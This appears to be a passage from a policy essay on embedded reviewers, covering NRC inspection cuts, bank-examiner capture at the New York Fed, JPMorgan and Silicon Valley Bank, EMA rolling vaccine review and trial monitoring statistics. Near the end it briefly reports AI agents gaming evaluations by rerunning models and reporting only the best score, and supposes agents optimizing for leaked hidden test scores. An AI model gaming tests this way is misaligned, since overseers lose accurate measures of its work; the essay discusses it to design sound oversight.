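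King also recommended fewer hours for reviewing corrosion caused by boric acid, citing survey data and the industry's performance. Such corrosion was the latent fault at Davis-Besse. King's list of drawbacks for the whole revision includes missed latent faults and later discovery of the first signs of decline.

Outside critics worry as much about the NRC's independence as about its inspection hours. Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the agency, told CNN that the United States no longer has an independent nuclear regulator (Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*). Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists blames executive orders that brought the agency under the White House. Jeremy Groom, an NRC official, defended the cuts, saying the affected inspections bring little safety benefit. An unnamed NRC staff member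 said inspectors had found problems that plants had missed. They did not expect the cuts to lead to another major accident, but did expect inspectors to overlook more.

Keeping two posts at every plant doesn't guarantee that experienced people fill them. Seven resident offices fell below 90% staffing in 2025, although the NRC says this was an improvement on previous years. Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most senior and experienced people, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. Marzano worried that residents would have to inspect more subjects with less support from regional specialists.

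The NRC plans to assess the effects by December 2028. A fall in findings would prove little, because shorter inspections and a higher threshold would both reduce findings even if plants became less safe. Shutdowns and accident precursors are better measures because they depend less on how much inspectors look, but a hidden fault may take years to affect either.

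## Whether embedded reviewers stay independent: on-site bank examiners

The NRC failed at Davis-Besse mostly because it didn't understand the problem. Critics of bank examiners more often complain that the examiners understand a problem but go easy on the bank. Government examiners work at the largest US banks all year, many at desks in the banks' own buildings. Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators with them. Their record is evidence on whether outsiders who spend years inside an organisation keep their independent judgment.

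### From a concern to an order

Two agencies do much of this work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, supervises the holding companies that own banks and also supervises some banks directly. Its Board in Washington sets examination policy, and its 12 regional Reserve Banks carry out the examinations.

Examiners at a large bank read its risk reports, board papers and internal audits. They meet the managers who run each business and the staff who are supposed to control its risks, and they examine selected subjects in more depth during the year. They judge how well managers run the bank but can't stop a trade they dislike. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of a 2023 review of its own supervision, they "do not manage or run the banks".

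Suppose an examiner reads that a bank has exceeded its own limit on losses from rising interest rates. She can mention this to the managers as an observation, which the bank doesn't have to resolve. If the problem is more serious, her agency can send the bank a "matter requiring attention", a confidential demand to correct a deficiency, or a "matter requiring immediate attention" if it is urgent. The bank replies with a plan, and examiners later check whether it worked.

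If a bank doesn't fix a problem that examiners have raised, supervisors can lower its rating. They can also draw up a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action that commits the bank's board to specific corrective steps. If they need to go further, they can issue a formal order and impose fines.

More people have to agree at each step. A Reserve Bank has the authority to change most ratings, but its supervisors usually seek the agreement of Board staff first. For a bank with more than $100 billion in assets, Board staff must approve any enforcement action. The examiner who first sees a problem may therefore have little say in how it is handled.

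### How capture happens

A reviewer is captured when she drifts towards the interests or outlook of the organisation she reviews, which can happen without bribery. One cause is that an on-site examiner relies on the bank for almost everything she reads. If managers find her unpleasant, they can answer slowly or send less, so she may soften her criticism to keep the information coming.

An examiner who works inside a bank sees its staff every day and may come to regard the bank's habits as normal, even if she makes no friends there.

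An examiner's career prospects can also affect her independence, because banks hire former examiners and pay them well. If she wants such a job, she might avoid making enemies. But banks also value people who can find difficult problems, so ambition could make her tougher. Her current employer has at least as much influence over her career. If her managers dislike complaints from banks, she can learn to avoid causing them even if she never thinks of working for a bank.

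A culture of consensus at the regulator can also protect a bank. When a finding has to pass through several layers of managers, each can weaken it and no one is responsible for the delay. This can frustrate even an examiner who has no sympathy for the bank, so it isn't necessarily capture. The bank's problem goes uncorrected either way, but moving the examiner to another building would help only if the bank's influence on her was the cause.

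### Beim's report and Segarra's recordings

In 2009 William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, invited David Beim to study what had happened at the bank before the 2008 financial crisis. Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, had already studied the bank's examinations in 1997. In Senate testimony, Beim (2014) recalled that the earlier study was well received and changed how examiners worked.

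His new report was much harsher. According to an article republished by Common Dreams (2014), it described groupthink and layers of vetting that watered down findings. Examiners were afraid to speak up in case they made a mistake or contradicted their superiors. Some employees believed that supervisors' "excessive deference" to banks had made them less aggressive in finding and pursuing problems. According to Bloomberg, examiners based in banks relied on good relationships with bankers and often thought that avoiding confrontation helped.

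One supervisor told Beim's team that he had seen capture set in "within three weeks on the job" (CU Times, 2014). That is too soon for close friendships to form, so if he was right, newcomers were probably picking up the habits of the examiners around them.

Beim's evidence came from people looking back on a crisis, and he had no comparison group of examiners who worked outside the banks. His report is therefore much stronger evidence that deference was common at the New York Fed than that working inside the banks caused it.

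The report became public through a lawsuit by Carmen Segarra, a lawyer the New York Fed hired in 2011 to examine Goldman Sachs from inside the bank. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed fired her in 2012 after about seven months. Segarra said it fired her for doing what Beim had recommended.

She had also secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. The news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* reported on them in September 2014. On one recording, a senior New York Fed official describes a Goldman deal as legal but shady, yet the examiners question the bank about it only mildly.

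The New York Fed categorically rejected the allegations about the integrity of its supervision and said that it based personnel decisions on job performance. A judge dismissed Segarra's suit on legal grounds in 2014, so no court decided which account of her dismissal was true. The recordings are better evidence than recollections, but they come from one employee's months on one team. They also can't establish whether she was right about Goldman's policy. Superiors who overrule an examiner because they are too close to the bank can sound much like superiors who overrule her because they think she is mistaken.

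### The London Whale

In early 2012 a London trading operation of JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, made very large bets on complex credit instruments. Other traders nicknamed one of the people responsible, Bruno Iksil, the "London Whale". The bets lost $6.2 billion.

Thomas Curry, who then headed the OCC, told senators that year that about 65 of the agency's examiners worked on site at JPMorgan. Yet the OCC and the Federal Reserve asked for more information about the trades only after press reports, the first of which Bloomberg News published on 5 April, according to Financial Advisor. On 10 April, the first trading day after the reports, the portfolio lost $415 million. A JPMorgan spokesman told reporters that regulators were fully aware of the activity, but a Senate subcommittee later found that this was untrue.

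The bank had tried to hide the losses from regulators and the public (Los Angeles Times, 2013), but the subcommittee's March 2013 report also criticised the OCC for failing to discover the trades and investigate them properly. A reviewer with broad access still has to know what to ask for. Journalists learned of the trades from people in the market, whom the examiners could also have asked.

The examiners also had trouble getting information they already knew about. Scott Waterhouse, who led the OCC's team at JPMorgan, told the subcommittee that the bank's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, had once ordered executives to stop sending the agency certain data because he thought it was too much. The bank said it had limited the data partly because of a security breach. When its chief financial officer agreed to resume the reports, Dimon reportedly raised his voice in anger. Waterhouse also recalled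 executives yelling at examiners and calling them "stupid", according to Treasury & Risk (2013). Open hostility, like the friendly relations Beim described, can lead examiners to ask for less.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had recorded many of its weaknesses before it failed. The bank served technology companies, whose deposits helped it triple in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of the deposits were too large for government insurance to cover, and the bank had put much of the money into long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and depositors began to withdraw their money.

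On 8 March 2023 the bank's owner announced a $1.8 billion loss on the sale of securities. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after. The two amounts together were about 85% of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

SVB was never in the group of largest banks, so its failure is a weak test of permanent residence inside a bank. It is a better test of whether supervisors act on what they find. The Federal Reserve's review of April 2023 gives this sequence:

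| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | Scheduled supervision hours fall by over 40%, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grows |
| 2020 and 2021 | Examiners note weak control of interest-rate risk but issue no formal finding on it |
| March 2021 | The San Francisco Reserve Bank sets up a new team of 20 people, up from about 8 |
| November 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on how the bank plans for withdrawals |
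| May 2022 | Three findings call the bank's governance and risk management inadequate |
| From July 2022 | The bank repeatedly fails its own test of whether it could survive heavy withdrawals |
| August 2022 | Supervisors downgrade the bank for the first time since 2017 |
| November 2022 | A finding calls the bank's interest-rate simulations unreliable |
| March 2023 | The bank fails before supervisors deliver a memorandum of understanding that they have spent over seven months preparing |

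The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The first downgrade came nine months after the six findings of November 2021, and the bank failed seven months later. A delay in correcting an error does the same harm as a delay in finding it. In the earlier model, which used invented numbers, 56 days of delay cancelled concurrent review's advantage over the gate.

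The number of findings can also mislead. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in October 2026 that SVB had received 54 findings between 2019 and its failure, roughly one a month. None had addressed its core interest-rate and liquidity risks (liquidity is the ability to pay depositors who want their money), according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. This seems to conflict with the 2023 review, which lists findings on both subjects. The disagreement may be about what counts as addressing a risk, since a bank can satisfy a demand for a better interest-rate model and still hold the same dangerous securities.

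In its 2023 review, the Federal Reserve attributed the supervisors' slowness to a consensus-driven approach in which they kept gathering evidence as SVB deteriorated. It partly blamed weaker rules after a 2018 law and a change in attitude under Randal Quarles, the vice chair for supervision from 2017 to 2021. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to prove more before they acted, although no formal policy required this. In 2021 they had told SVB to expect a memorandum of understanding about its information technology, then dropped it because they felt policymakers would not pursue it.

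In September 2026 Bowman announced preliminary findings from a new review by Starling, a consulting firm. Starling concluded that supervisors knew or should have known of SVB's vulnerabilities by March 2022, a year before the bank failed. It attributed the delay in acting partly to a longstanding "culture of risk aversion" and to confusion over who could decide, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Some staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. Starling found that neither the 2018 changes nor any directive from Quarles had caused the delay.

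Both reviews conclude that supervisors wanted too much certainty, but they disagree about how this habit began. Beim's report described a risk-averse culture in 2009, which supports Starling's view that the habit was old. Bowman also notes that Quarles had left the post by the time the problems were most apparent. But an attitude he encouraged could have outlasted him, and the IT memorandum that staff abandoned is direct evidence that they were guessing at what policymakers wanted.

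Both reviewers' independence is open to question. The Federal Reserve's own staff wrote the 2023 review, and the Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* now describes it as expedited and limited in scope. Starling is an outside firm, but a June 2026 letter to Bowman, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), called it "deeply connected" to Quarles. The letter also noted that Bowman had voted for the deregulation in question. When Bowman announced Starling's findings, the Federal Reserve had not released the full report, so outsiders could not check its reasoning.

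Neither review shows that SVB won over its supervisors. The 2023 review found no evidence of unethical behaviour by supervisors, and their letters to the bank were blunt. The supervisors might have done better if they had needed to persuade fewer people inside the Federal Reserve, even with the same relationship to the bank.

### Whether closer supervision makes banks safer

Famous failures are a biased sample, because nobody hears about the losses examiners prevented. Two studies compare banks that received more supervision with banks that received less.

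In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser (2020) matched banks that were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts. Each Reserve Bank concentrates on the largest banks in its own district, so a medium-sized bank can get more attention in a district with few big banks than it would in New York. Records of supervisors' working hours confirmed that highly ranked banks received more attention than their size and risk would explain. The banks under closer supervision had less risky loans and less volatile results, and they suffered less in downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn less.

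John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied a sudden loss of supervision in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*. In 1983 a federal office that supervised savings institutions in several southern states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas. Most of its supervisory staff did not move with it, and examinations became less frequent. The institutions it supervised then grew faster, made riskier loans and failed more often than comparable ones elsewhere. The district included Texas, where a collapse in oil prices soon hurt lenders of every kind, but that slump explains the failures better than it explains the riskier lending that came before it.

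The two studies found effects in the same direction despite different weaknesses in their designs, so a real effect is likely. They are less informative about embedding because both measure the amount of supervision, and the same hours might have worked as well off-site. All five economists worked for the Federal Reserve, which has an interest in the answer, although the studies passed peer review at leading finance journals.

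If supervision reduces risk on average, examiners can't be so captured that they achieve nothing. They could still be too lenient, though, because even a lenient examiner can do some good. A bank that expects questions about a loan may decide not to make it.

### Remedies and their cost in knowledge

Agencies commonly limit social ties by moving examiners to a different bank after several years. The examination team loses knowledge of the bank with each move. If a new examiner needs a year to understand a bank, she spends a fifth of a five-year posting learning, or a third of a three-year one. An agency can reduce the loss by moving a few people at a time.

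SVB's history suggests that bringing in new examiners does not guarantee a fresh view. The team that took over in 2021 needed considerable time to complete its first assessments. It also inherited a satisfactory rating, which became its default view of the bank and made a downgrade harder. In November 2021 the team judged SVB's liquidity problems to be foundational, but questioned whether it could reasonably change a rating issued only that July. The team could have reduced the old rating's influence by rating the bank itself before looking at that rating.

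An agency can also move examiners out of the bank's buildings. The OCC planned to do this at large banks but abandoned the plan during Donald Trump's first presidency. Distance weakens examiners' social ties to bank staff but makes them rely more on what the bank chooses to send. Bowman argued in 2023 that supervisors who only analyse a bank's data from elsewhere miss chances to question managers about their strategy and risk management, according to American Banker. Examiners could work from a government office and still have the right to enter the bank at any time, though they would lose some information, mainly the chance remarks that people make to someone who is always around.

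Cross-bank teams examine one subject, such as liquidity, at several banks. They learn what is normal across the industry, so they don't take one bank's habits as the standard. But they know each bank less well, and their timetable may not suit a bank in trouble. In 2022 SVB's supervisors had grounds for a stronger warning about liquidity, but the Federal Reserve's record suggests that they wanted to wait for a cross-bank review planned for 2023, which did find further problems.

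Cooling-off periods are meant to limit the influence of career prospects on examiners. US law bars certain senior examiners, for one year after they leave the government, from taking paid work with a bank they oversaw. The current team keeps its knowledge under this rule, but the rule may discourage specialists who would like to return to banking. Examiners can also join a different bank immediately, or wait out the year and join the one they oversaw.

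None of these measures would have sped up the delivery of SVB's memorandum. To counter a culture of consensus, an agency can name one person to make decisions, set a deadline for each decision, or let examiners take concerns to their managers' superiors. The Federal Reserve has started to require monthly reports in which examiners can raise concerns directly with senior supervisors. The reports help only if examiners believe that raising a concern won't harm them.

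### Bank supervision in 2026

Bowman took charge of supervision in 2025 and has changed its staffing, priorities and chain of command. In October 2025 she announced that the supervision division would shrink by 30% within a year, from 500 employees to 350, according to Quartz's *Federal Reserve plans to cut banking oversight staff by 30%*. The regional Reserve Banks conduct most examinations, so this figure doesn't show how many examiners will be lost from inside banks. Even before these cuts, the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3% between 2016 and 2022 while the banking sector's assets grew by 37%.

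Bowman also wants examiners to concentrate on "core and material financial risks", as she said in a January 2026 speech (*Modernizing Supervision And Regulation*). The following month, the Federal Reserve began reviewing findings that banks had yet to resolve. It will keep a finding only if the deficiency would create "a significant probability of higher-than-normal harm" to the bank's financial condition if not corrected in time. Concerns about policies, procedures or controls are not enough by themselves, according to Bloomberg's *Federal Reserve to Drop Some Prior Demands on Banks to Fix Flaws*. The Federal Reserve can downgrade some findings to observations, which banks may leave unresolved.

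The case for narrower priorities has support beyond Bowman. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that supervision had come to resemble "examination-as-management consulting" and that supervisors had lost sight of core dangers. At SVB, a narrower focus might have led examiners to treat interest-rate risk as urgent instead of mentioning it in advisories.

But the new test could also have prevented useful warnings. SVB's six liquidity findings concerned how the bank managed a risk that had not yet done any harm, so an examiner in November 2021 might have struggled to show a significant probability of damage. Bowman blames the delay at SVB on staff who would not act until they were certain, but a higher threshold for findings requires them to be more certain before they act.

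Career pressure on examiners may have grown too. Mint's *How Trump’s ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* cites people interviewed by the Wall Street Journal who said that some examiners took the new policies as a signal to avoid being tough, and that supervisors sidelined some examiners or took them off the job after banks complained to Bowman. Daniel Tarullo, a former Federal Reserve governor, said examiners learn that those who push harder get reprimanded and miss promotion. These are anonymous accounts and a critic's view. If they are accurate, banks now influence examiners through the examiners' own employer, and rotating examiners or moving their desks to another building would not protect them.

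In October 2026 Bowman announced that five regional leaders would oversee supervision, replacing the existing arrangement by Reserve Bank district. She called the current committees "a source for plausible deniability", according to The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says*. Examiners will keep their current locations and banks, according to Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026). The plan therefore changes who decides what to do with an examiner's findings, but not her relationship with the bank. With clear authority, a regional leader could have sent SVB its memorandum months earlier, or decided alone that it didn't need one.

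## Judging evidence as it arrives: rolling vaccine review and trial monitoring committees

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors kept gathering evidence until the bank failed. Medical researchers also risk acting too soon, because a trial's early results can look very different from its final ones. Drug regulators and trial committees have therefore had to work out how to judge evidence as it arrives and when to act on it.

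### How a rolling review works

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the European Union, and the European Commission then decides whether to authorise them. A company must normally submit all its data in a formal application at the start of the assessment. In a rolling review, the agency's human medicines committee reviews study data as they become available, before the company applies, according to EMA's *Update on rolling review of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine*.

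EMA's committee begins a rolling review once early results look promising. EMA said at the time that the committee started its first rolling review of a COVID-19 vaccine, AstraZeneca's, because preliminary studies suggested that the vaccine triggered antibodies and immune cells that target the virus.

The company then sends its data in packages. Assessors from national regulators read each package, and the committee sends the company questions. The cycle repeats when the company sends its answers and the next package. When the committee decides it has enough data, the company submits its formal application. The committee gives an opinion on the application, and the Commission makes the decision.

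The order of the packages depends on what is ready. For the BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine, laboratory results came before data from the large trials. According to Stockwatch, EMA began its review of an adapted version with manufacturing data, before anyone had settled exactly which variants it would target.

The review is concurrent but still ends in a gate, because no company can market a vaccine in the EU until it is authorised. EMA also said it would apply its usual standards for quality, safety and effectiveness.

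Early review can catch a fault while there is still time to correct it. In 2021 the journalist Serena Tinari reported in the *BMJ* on emails that hackers had stolen from EMA. According to the emails, EMA staff were worried in November 2020, before BioNTech's formal application, about vaccine from the planned commercial production. About 55% of its RNA, the active ingredient, was intact, compared with about 78% in the trial batches. EMA lodged formal objections, and by the end of the month newer batches were reportedly back at 70–75%. EMA has said that the hackers altered some of the emails before publishing them. If the account is right, a reviewer who had waited for the complete file would have raised the problem weeks later.

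### Four vaccines

EMA began its reviews of the AstraZeneca and BioNTech/Pfizer vaccines within five days of each other, according to the Danish Medicines Agency's *A rolling review of one more potential COVID-19 vaccine has started* (2020). Reviews of the Moderna and Janssen vaccines followed later in 2020. The application dates below are the days EMA announced each application.

| Vaccine | Review began | Application | Opinion | Days before application | Days after |
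|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | 1 October 2020 | 12 January 2021 | 29 January 2021 | 103 | 17 |
| BioNTech/Pfizer | 6 October 2020 | 1 December 2020 | 21 December 2020 | 56 | 20 |
| Moderna | 16 November 2020 | 1 December 2020 | 6 January 2021 | 15 | 36 |
| Janssen | 1 December 2020 | 16 February 2021 | 11 March 2021 | 77 | 23 |

A standard assessment allows up to 210 days after the application, not counting the time a company takes to answer questions. For these vaccines, the committee took 17 to 36 days. But the whole review, including the period before the application, took 51 to 120 days, and the assessors did much of their work in that earlier period. Moderna's vaccine had the shortest review before its application and the longest after it, while AstraZeneca's had the reverse. Four cases are too few to prove much, but the pattern is what we would expect if rolling review moved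 work earlier without removing it.

Rolling review was only one reason these vaccines were authorised quickly. EMA also gave them priority over other work, and the Commission granted conditional authorisations, which allow a company to supply some of the data later.

### The cost in staff time

Rolling review takes more staff time than a standard assessment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an application has four data packages and assessors need 10 days to read each one. If all four arrive together, the assessors finish 40 days later. If the packages arrive a month apart, the assessors spend another 3 days on each of the last three, because they must reopen the file and check the new data against the old. The work then takes 49 days, but the company waits only 13 days after the last package arrives.

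Cutting the wait by 27 days is well worth nine extra days of work when an epidemic is killing thousands of people a week. The extra work is harder to justify for a medicine only slightly better than existing ones, since the same assessors could be working on something else. EMA therefore describes rolling review as a tool for public health emergencies.

Some of the assessors' work may also be wasted if a company never applies. When EMA began to review a vaccine from the German company CureVac, it said it expected to need less time than usual for "an eventual application" but could not predict the timetable.

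### Phased review in the new EU law

The EU has now decided to offer a similar process, called phased review, outside emergencies. Its new pharmaceutical legislation enters into force on 23 December 2026, according to RAPS's *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (2026). Most of it will apply from late 2028, and *A new pharmaceutical framework for Europe* (2026), from the Commission's health department, DG SANTE, does not list phased review among the exceptions.

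The final compromise text is in the Council of the European Union's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026). It lets EMA offer phased review for three groups of medicines:

- those likely to meet an unmet medical need and to be of major interest for public health
- certain antimicrobials, including drugs against high-priority resistant bacteria
- those for use in an actual or potential public health emergency.

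EMA's human medicines committee advises on whether the data are mature enough for a phased review, and EMA then decides whether to offer one. EMA can suspend or cancel the review at any stage if the data prove too immature or the medicine no longer qualifies. This lets the agency limit wasted work.

Phased review covers "complete data packages for individual modules", such as the part of an application on manufacturing. Assessors will therefore reread less than they did in 2020, but they will see each part of the evidence later. The committee must still give an opinion on the application, now within a new limit of 180 days.

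The same regulation will generally require companies to submit the raw data from their trials, but it lets EMA decide which data are relevant and does not require the agency to examine them all. Reviewers with access to all the data may therefore leave some unexamined, which matters even more when AI agents produce the data.

### Committees that look inside a trial

EMA's assessors read results after a company has extracted them from a study. A data monitoring committee sees results while a study is still under way, usually before the people who run it do. Such committees are the closest precedent in medicine for monitoring research as it happens.

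In October 2020, while EMA was reading laboratory data on the BioNTech/Pfizer vaccine, tens of thousands of volunteers in a trial had received either the vaccine or a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. In early November the trial's monitoring committee compared the two groups after 94 cases of COVID-19, and the companies announced that the vaccine was more than 90% effective. The final analysis included 162 cases in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group.

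A monitoring committee usually has a few members, including a statistician and doctors who know the disease. They take no part in running the trial and should have no financial interest in the result. Qualified people without these ties can be hard to find in a small field. The EU regulation addresses a similar shortage at EMA by letting experts with competing interests submit observations but excluding them from the discussion and the decision.

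| Person or group | Information during a typical blinded trial |
|---|---|
| Participants and their doctors | The participant's own care and symptoms, but not which treatment the participant receives |
| Investigators and the sponsor | Enrolment, missing data and total events in both groups together |
| Independent statistician | Results for each group, which she puts in a confidential report |
| Monitoring committee | The confidential report |

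The committee normally meets every few months. In an open session, the investigators can explain how recruitment is going and answer questions. They then leave, and the committee discusses the results for each group. It recommends that the sponsor continue the trial, change it or stop it. It usually reveals the figures only if the trial is to stop.

The sponsor decides whether to stop a trial, so the monitoring committee has no stop authority in the strict sense. Its advice is still hard to ignore, because a sponsor who continued against it would have to defend that choice to regulators and ethics committees if participants were harmed.

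A dispute in March 2021 shows how this pressure works. AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine had been 79% effective in an American trial. The monitoring committee told the company and US government agencies that the figure might be based on outdated data. One of the agencies published the concern the next day, and two days later AstraZeneca gave a figure of 76%. The committee couldn't correct the announcement itself, but it could take its concern to a public agency that was willing to publish it.

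Members of a monitoring committee work elsewhere and know the trial mainly through reports, so they are not embedded. But they see results that the sponsor's own employees are not allowed to see. Employee-level access would therefore give them less of the trial's most important information than they already have.

### Why investigators stay blind

Investigators who knew that a drug was outperforming the placebo might stop enrolling their sickest patients, for fear they would be given the placebo. They might also watch the placebo group more closely or interpret an ambiguous symptom in the drug's favour. Participants who learned of the results could drop out, and a sponsor could change the trial's main measure of success to one on which the drug was doing well.

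None of this requires dishonesty, since a doctor who believes one treatment is better has a good reason to want it for her patient. But if enough doctors act on early results, the trial can no longer show whether those results were right.

Early results are often wrong. The Coronary Drug Project, a large American trial that began in the 1960s, tested several drugs in men who had survived a heart attack. In its first years, the death rate among men taking one of the drugs, clofibrate, was more than once statistically significantly lower than among men on placebo. But after five years, 20.0% of the men on clofibrate had died, compared with 20.9% of those on placebo. If investigators had seen the early figures, many would probably have started prescribing a drug that made almost no difference to survival.

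### The price of repeated looks

The clofibrate results passed the test early partly because the committee looked at them more than once. A standard test divides the observed difference between two groups by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. If a drug does nothing, the result, *z*, falls outside −1.96 to 1.96 in 5% of trials, so a committee that tests once, at the end, has a 5% risk of a false positive.

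Suppose instead that it tests after each fifth of the data and stops the trial the first time *z* leaves that range. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969) how fast the risk grows:

| Equally spaced looks | Risk of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

With no limit on the number of looks at the data, the risk of a false positive approaches 100%, because even a drug that does nothing will eventually produce results good enough to pass by chance.

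Five independent tests would carry a false-positive risk of 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The risk in a trial is lower because the looks share data. For example, half of the data at the second look were also included in the first, so the two results tend to agree.

AI agents can exploit the same weakness. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, some agents did so by rerunning a model in the hope of a better score. If each run has an independent 5% chance of passing a test by luck, the chance that at least one of five runs passes is 23%. Reporting only the best score would mislead anyone who didn't know about the other four runs, even if the score was accurate.

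### Boundaries that restore 5%

Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a solution in 1979. Their rule demands much stronger evidence at the early looks, so that most of the permitted 5% risk is left for the end. With *K* equally spaced looks, the committee stops at look *k* only if

|*z*| > *c*√(*K*/*k*),

where *c* is the number that makes the total risk of a false positive 5%. For five looks, *c* is 2.04.

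| Look | Share of the data | *z* needed to stop | Chance of passing this look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 4.1% |

The chances in the last column add up to more than 5% because a result that passes by luck at one look often passes at the next look too.

The boundary is easier to understand if the evidence is treated as a running total. Each fifth of the data adds a random amount, and if the drug does nothing, these amounts average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. The total after *k* fifths is *z*√*k*. Multiplying the boundary by √*k* gives *c*√*K*, which is 4.56 at every look, so the committee stops the trial when the total is at least 4.56 from zero in either direction. After one fifth of the data, a total that large is almost impossible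 by chance.

With this protection, the final test requires a *z* of 2.04 instead of 1.96, and a trial needs only about 3% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. The rule assumes that the committee has fixed the number and spacing of its looks in advance. Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed this requirement in 1983 with a method in which the committee decides beforehand how quickly to use up the 5% as data accumulate. The committee can then add a look if something other than the trial's results worries it.

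### A trial that stopped early

The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial, which began in 1978, gave 3,837 Americans who had recently had a heart attack either propranolol or a placebo. Its monitoring committee planned to review the data seven times, using an O'Brien–Fleming boundary.

At the first look, *z* was 1.68. At each of the next four, it was between 2.24 and 2.37, high enough to pass an ordinary significance test. The stopping boundary was higher, falling from 3.86 at the second look to 2.44 at the fifth, so the trial continued. At the sixth look, in October 1981, *z* reached 2.82, above the boundary of 2.23. The committee recommended stopping, and the trial ended about nine months early.

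By then 7.2% of the patients on propranolol had died, compared with 9.8% of those on placebo. The committee did not apply the boundary automatically, but also considered whether the result made medical sense and whether further follow-up was likely to reverse it. A boundary protects a committee from being misled by chance, but it doesn't show whether the trial has measured the right thing.

Committees usually require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. In the late 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to heart attack survivors to suppress irregular heartbeats, because these often precede sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had already suppressed. Its committee recommended stopping both in April 1989. Of 730 patients taking them, 56 had died, compared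 with 22 of 725 on placebo. The drugs had improved the measurement doctors relied on but killed some of the patients. No doctor could have seen this in her own practice, because heart patients often die even without these drugs.

### Whether early stopping exaggerates effects

A trial stops early for benefit when its interim results look unusually good, which may be partly luck. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary keeps the false positive rate at 5%, but a real effect can still look larger than it is.

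The boundary shows how large the error can be. Suppose a drug's true effect is 3.24 times the standard error that the trial will have at its end. An ordinary trial with a single test would have a 90% chance of detecting the effect. In a trial with five looks, *z* must reach 3.23 to stop the trial at the second look, when the standard error is still 1.58 times its final size. The estimated effect must therefore be at least 5.1 final standard errors, 57% too high. At the third look, the trial can stop with an estimate as low as 3.4 final standard errors, only 5% too high. Very early stops therefore overestimate the effect most, although this trial has only about a 12% chance of stopping by the second look.

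In a 2010 *JAMA* paper, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had tested the same treatments and run to completion. The relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the completed trials. If the completed trials found that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, for example, those that stopped early would typically have found a cut of about 43%. The gap was widest in trials that had recorded fewer than 500 deaths or other relevant events.

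Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes objected that this comparison overstates the problem. When several trials test the same treatment, the ones with lucky results are more likely to stop early. The completed trials have therefore been slightly unlucky on average, so on their own they underestimate the effect. This is a sound objection to the size of the estimate, but readers of an individual trial that stopped after a small number of events should still expect the true effect to be smaller than the trial reported.

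In the propranolol trial, the exaggeration seems to have been modest. The drug reduced the odds of death by about 28%, while a 1999 review of long-term beta blocker trials by Nick Freemantle and colleagues found an average reduction of 23%. Stopping early also let the patients on placebo take a drug that worked, which they would have gone without while researchers waited for a better estimate.

### Repeated looks in AI research

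A reviewer who watches AI research every day checks results far more often than any trial committee. Suppose Tarnbrook's reviewer tests daily for 20 days whether a new fix has changed some other safety score, and objects whenever the accumulated results are significant at the usual 5% level. Across 20 projects with harmless fixes, she would falsely object to about five. With a boundary designed for 20 looks, she would falsely object to about one. The researchers would have more reason to take her objections seriously, but she would need stronger evidence to report real damage in the first few days.

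The penalty applies only to results that vary by chance. If she opens the practice conversations and finds that they copy the format of the test, that finding holds even if she looks every day. So she needs a boundary for scores, but not for faults she can see in the code or data.

Blinding is harder to transfer. Tarnbrook could write a second sycophancy test in a different format and hide its results from the agents and the staff. On the second day, the agent's model would have done well on the first test and badly on the hidden one. But if the reviewer mentions the hidden scores, the agents can start to optimize for them, and the hidden test becomes as misleading as the first.

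Trial committees keep such secrets partly by staying away from the investigators. An embedded reviewer talks to the researchers every day, and even an unusual question from her could reveal which way the scores are going. Tarnbrook might do better to have someone outside the company hold the second test, while the embedded reviewer examines the work without knowing the results.

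## Embedded evaluators at AI companies: access, powers and the right to publish

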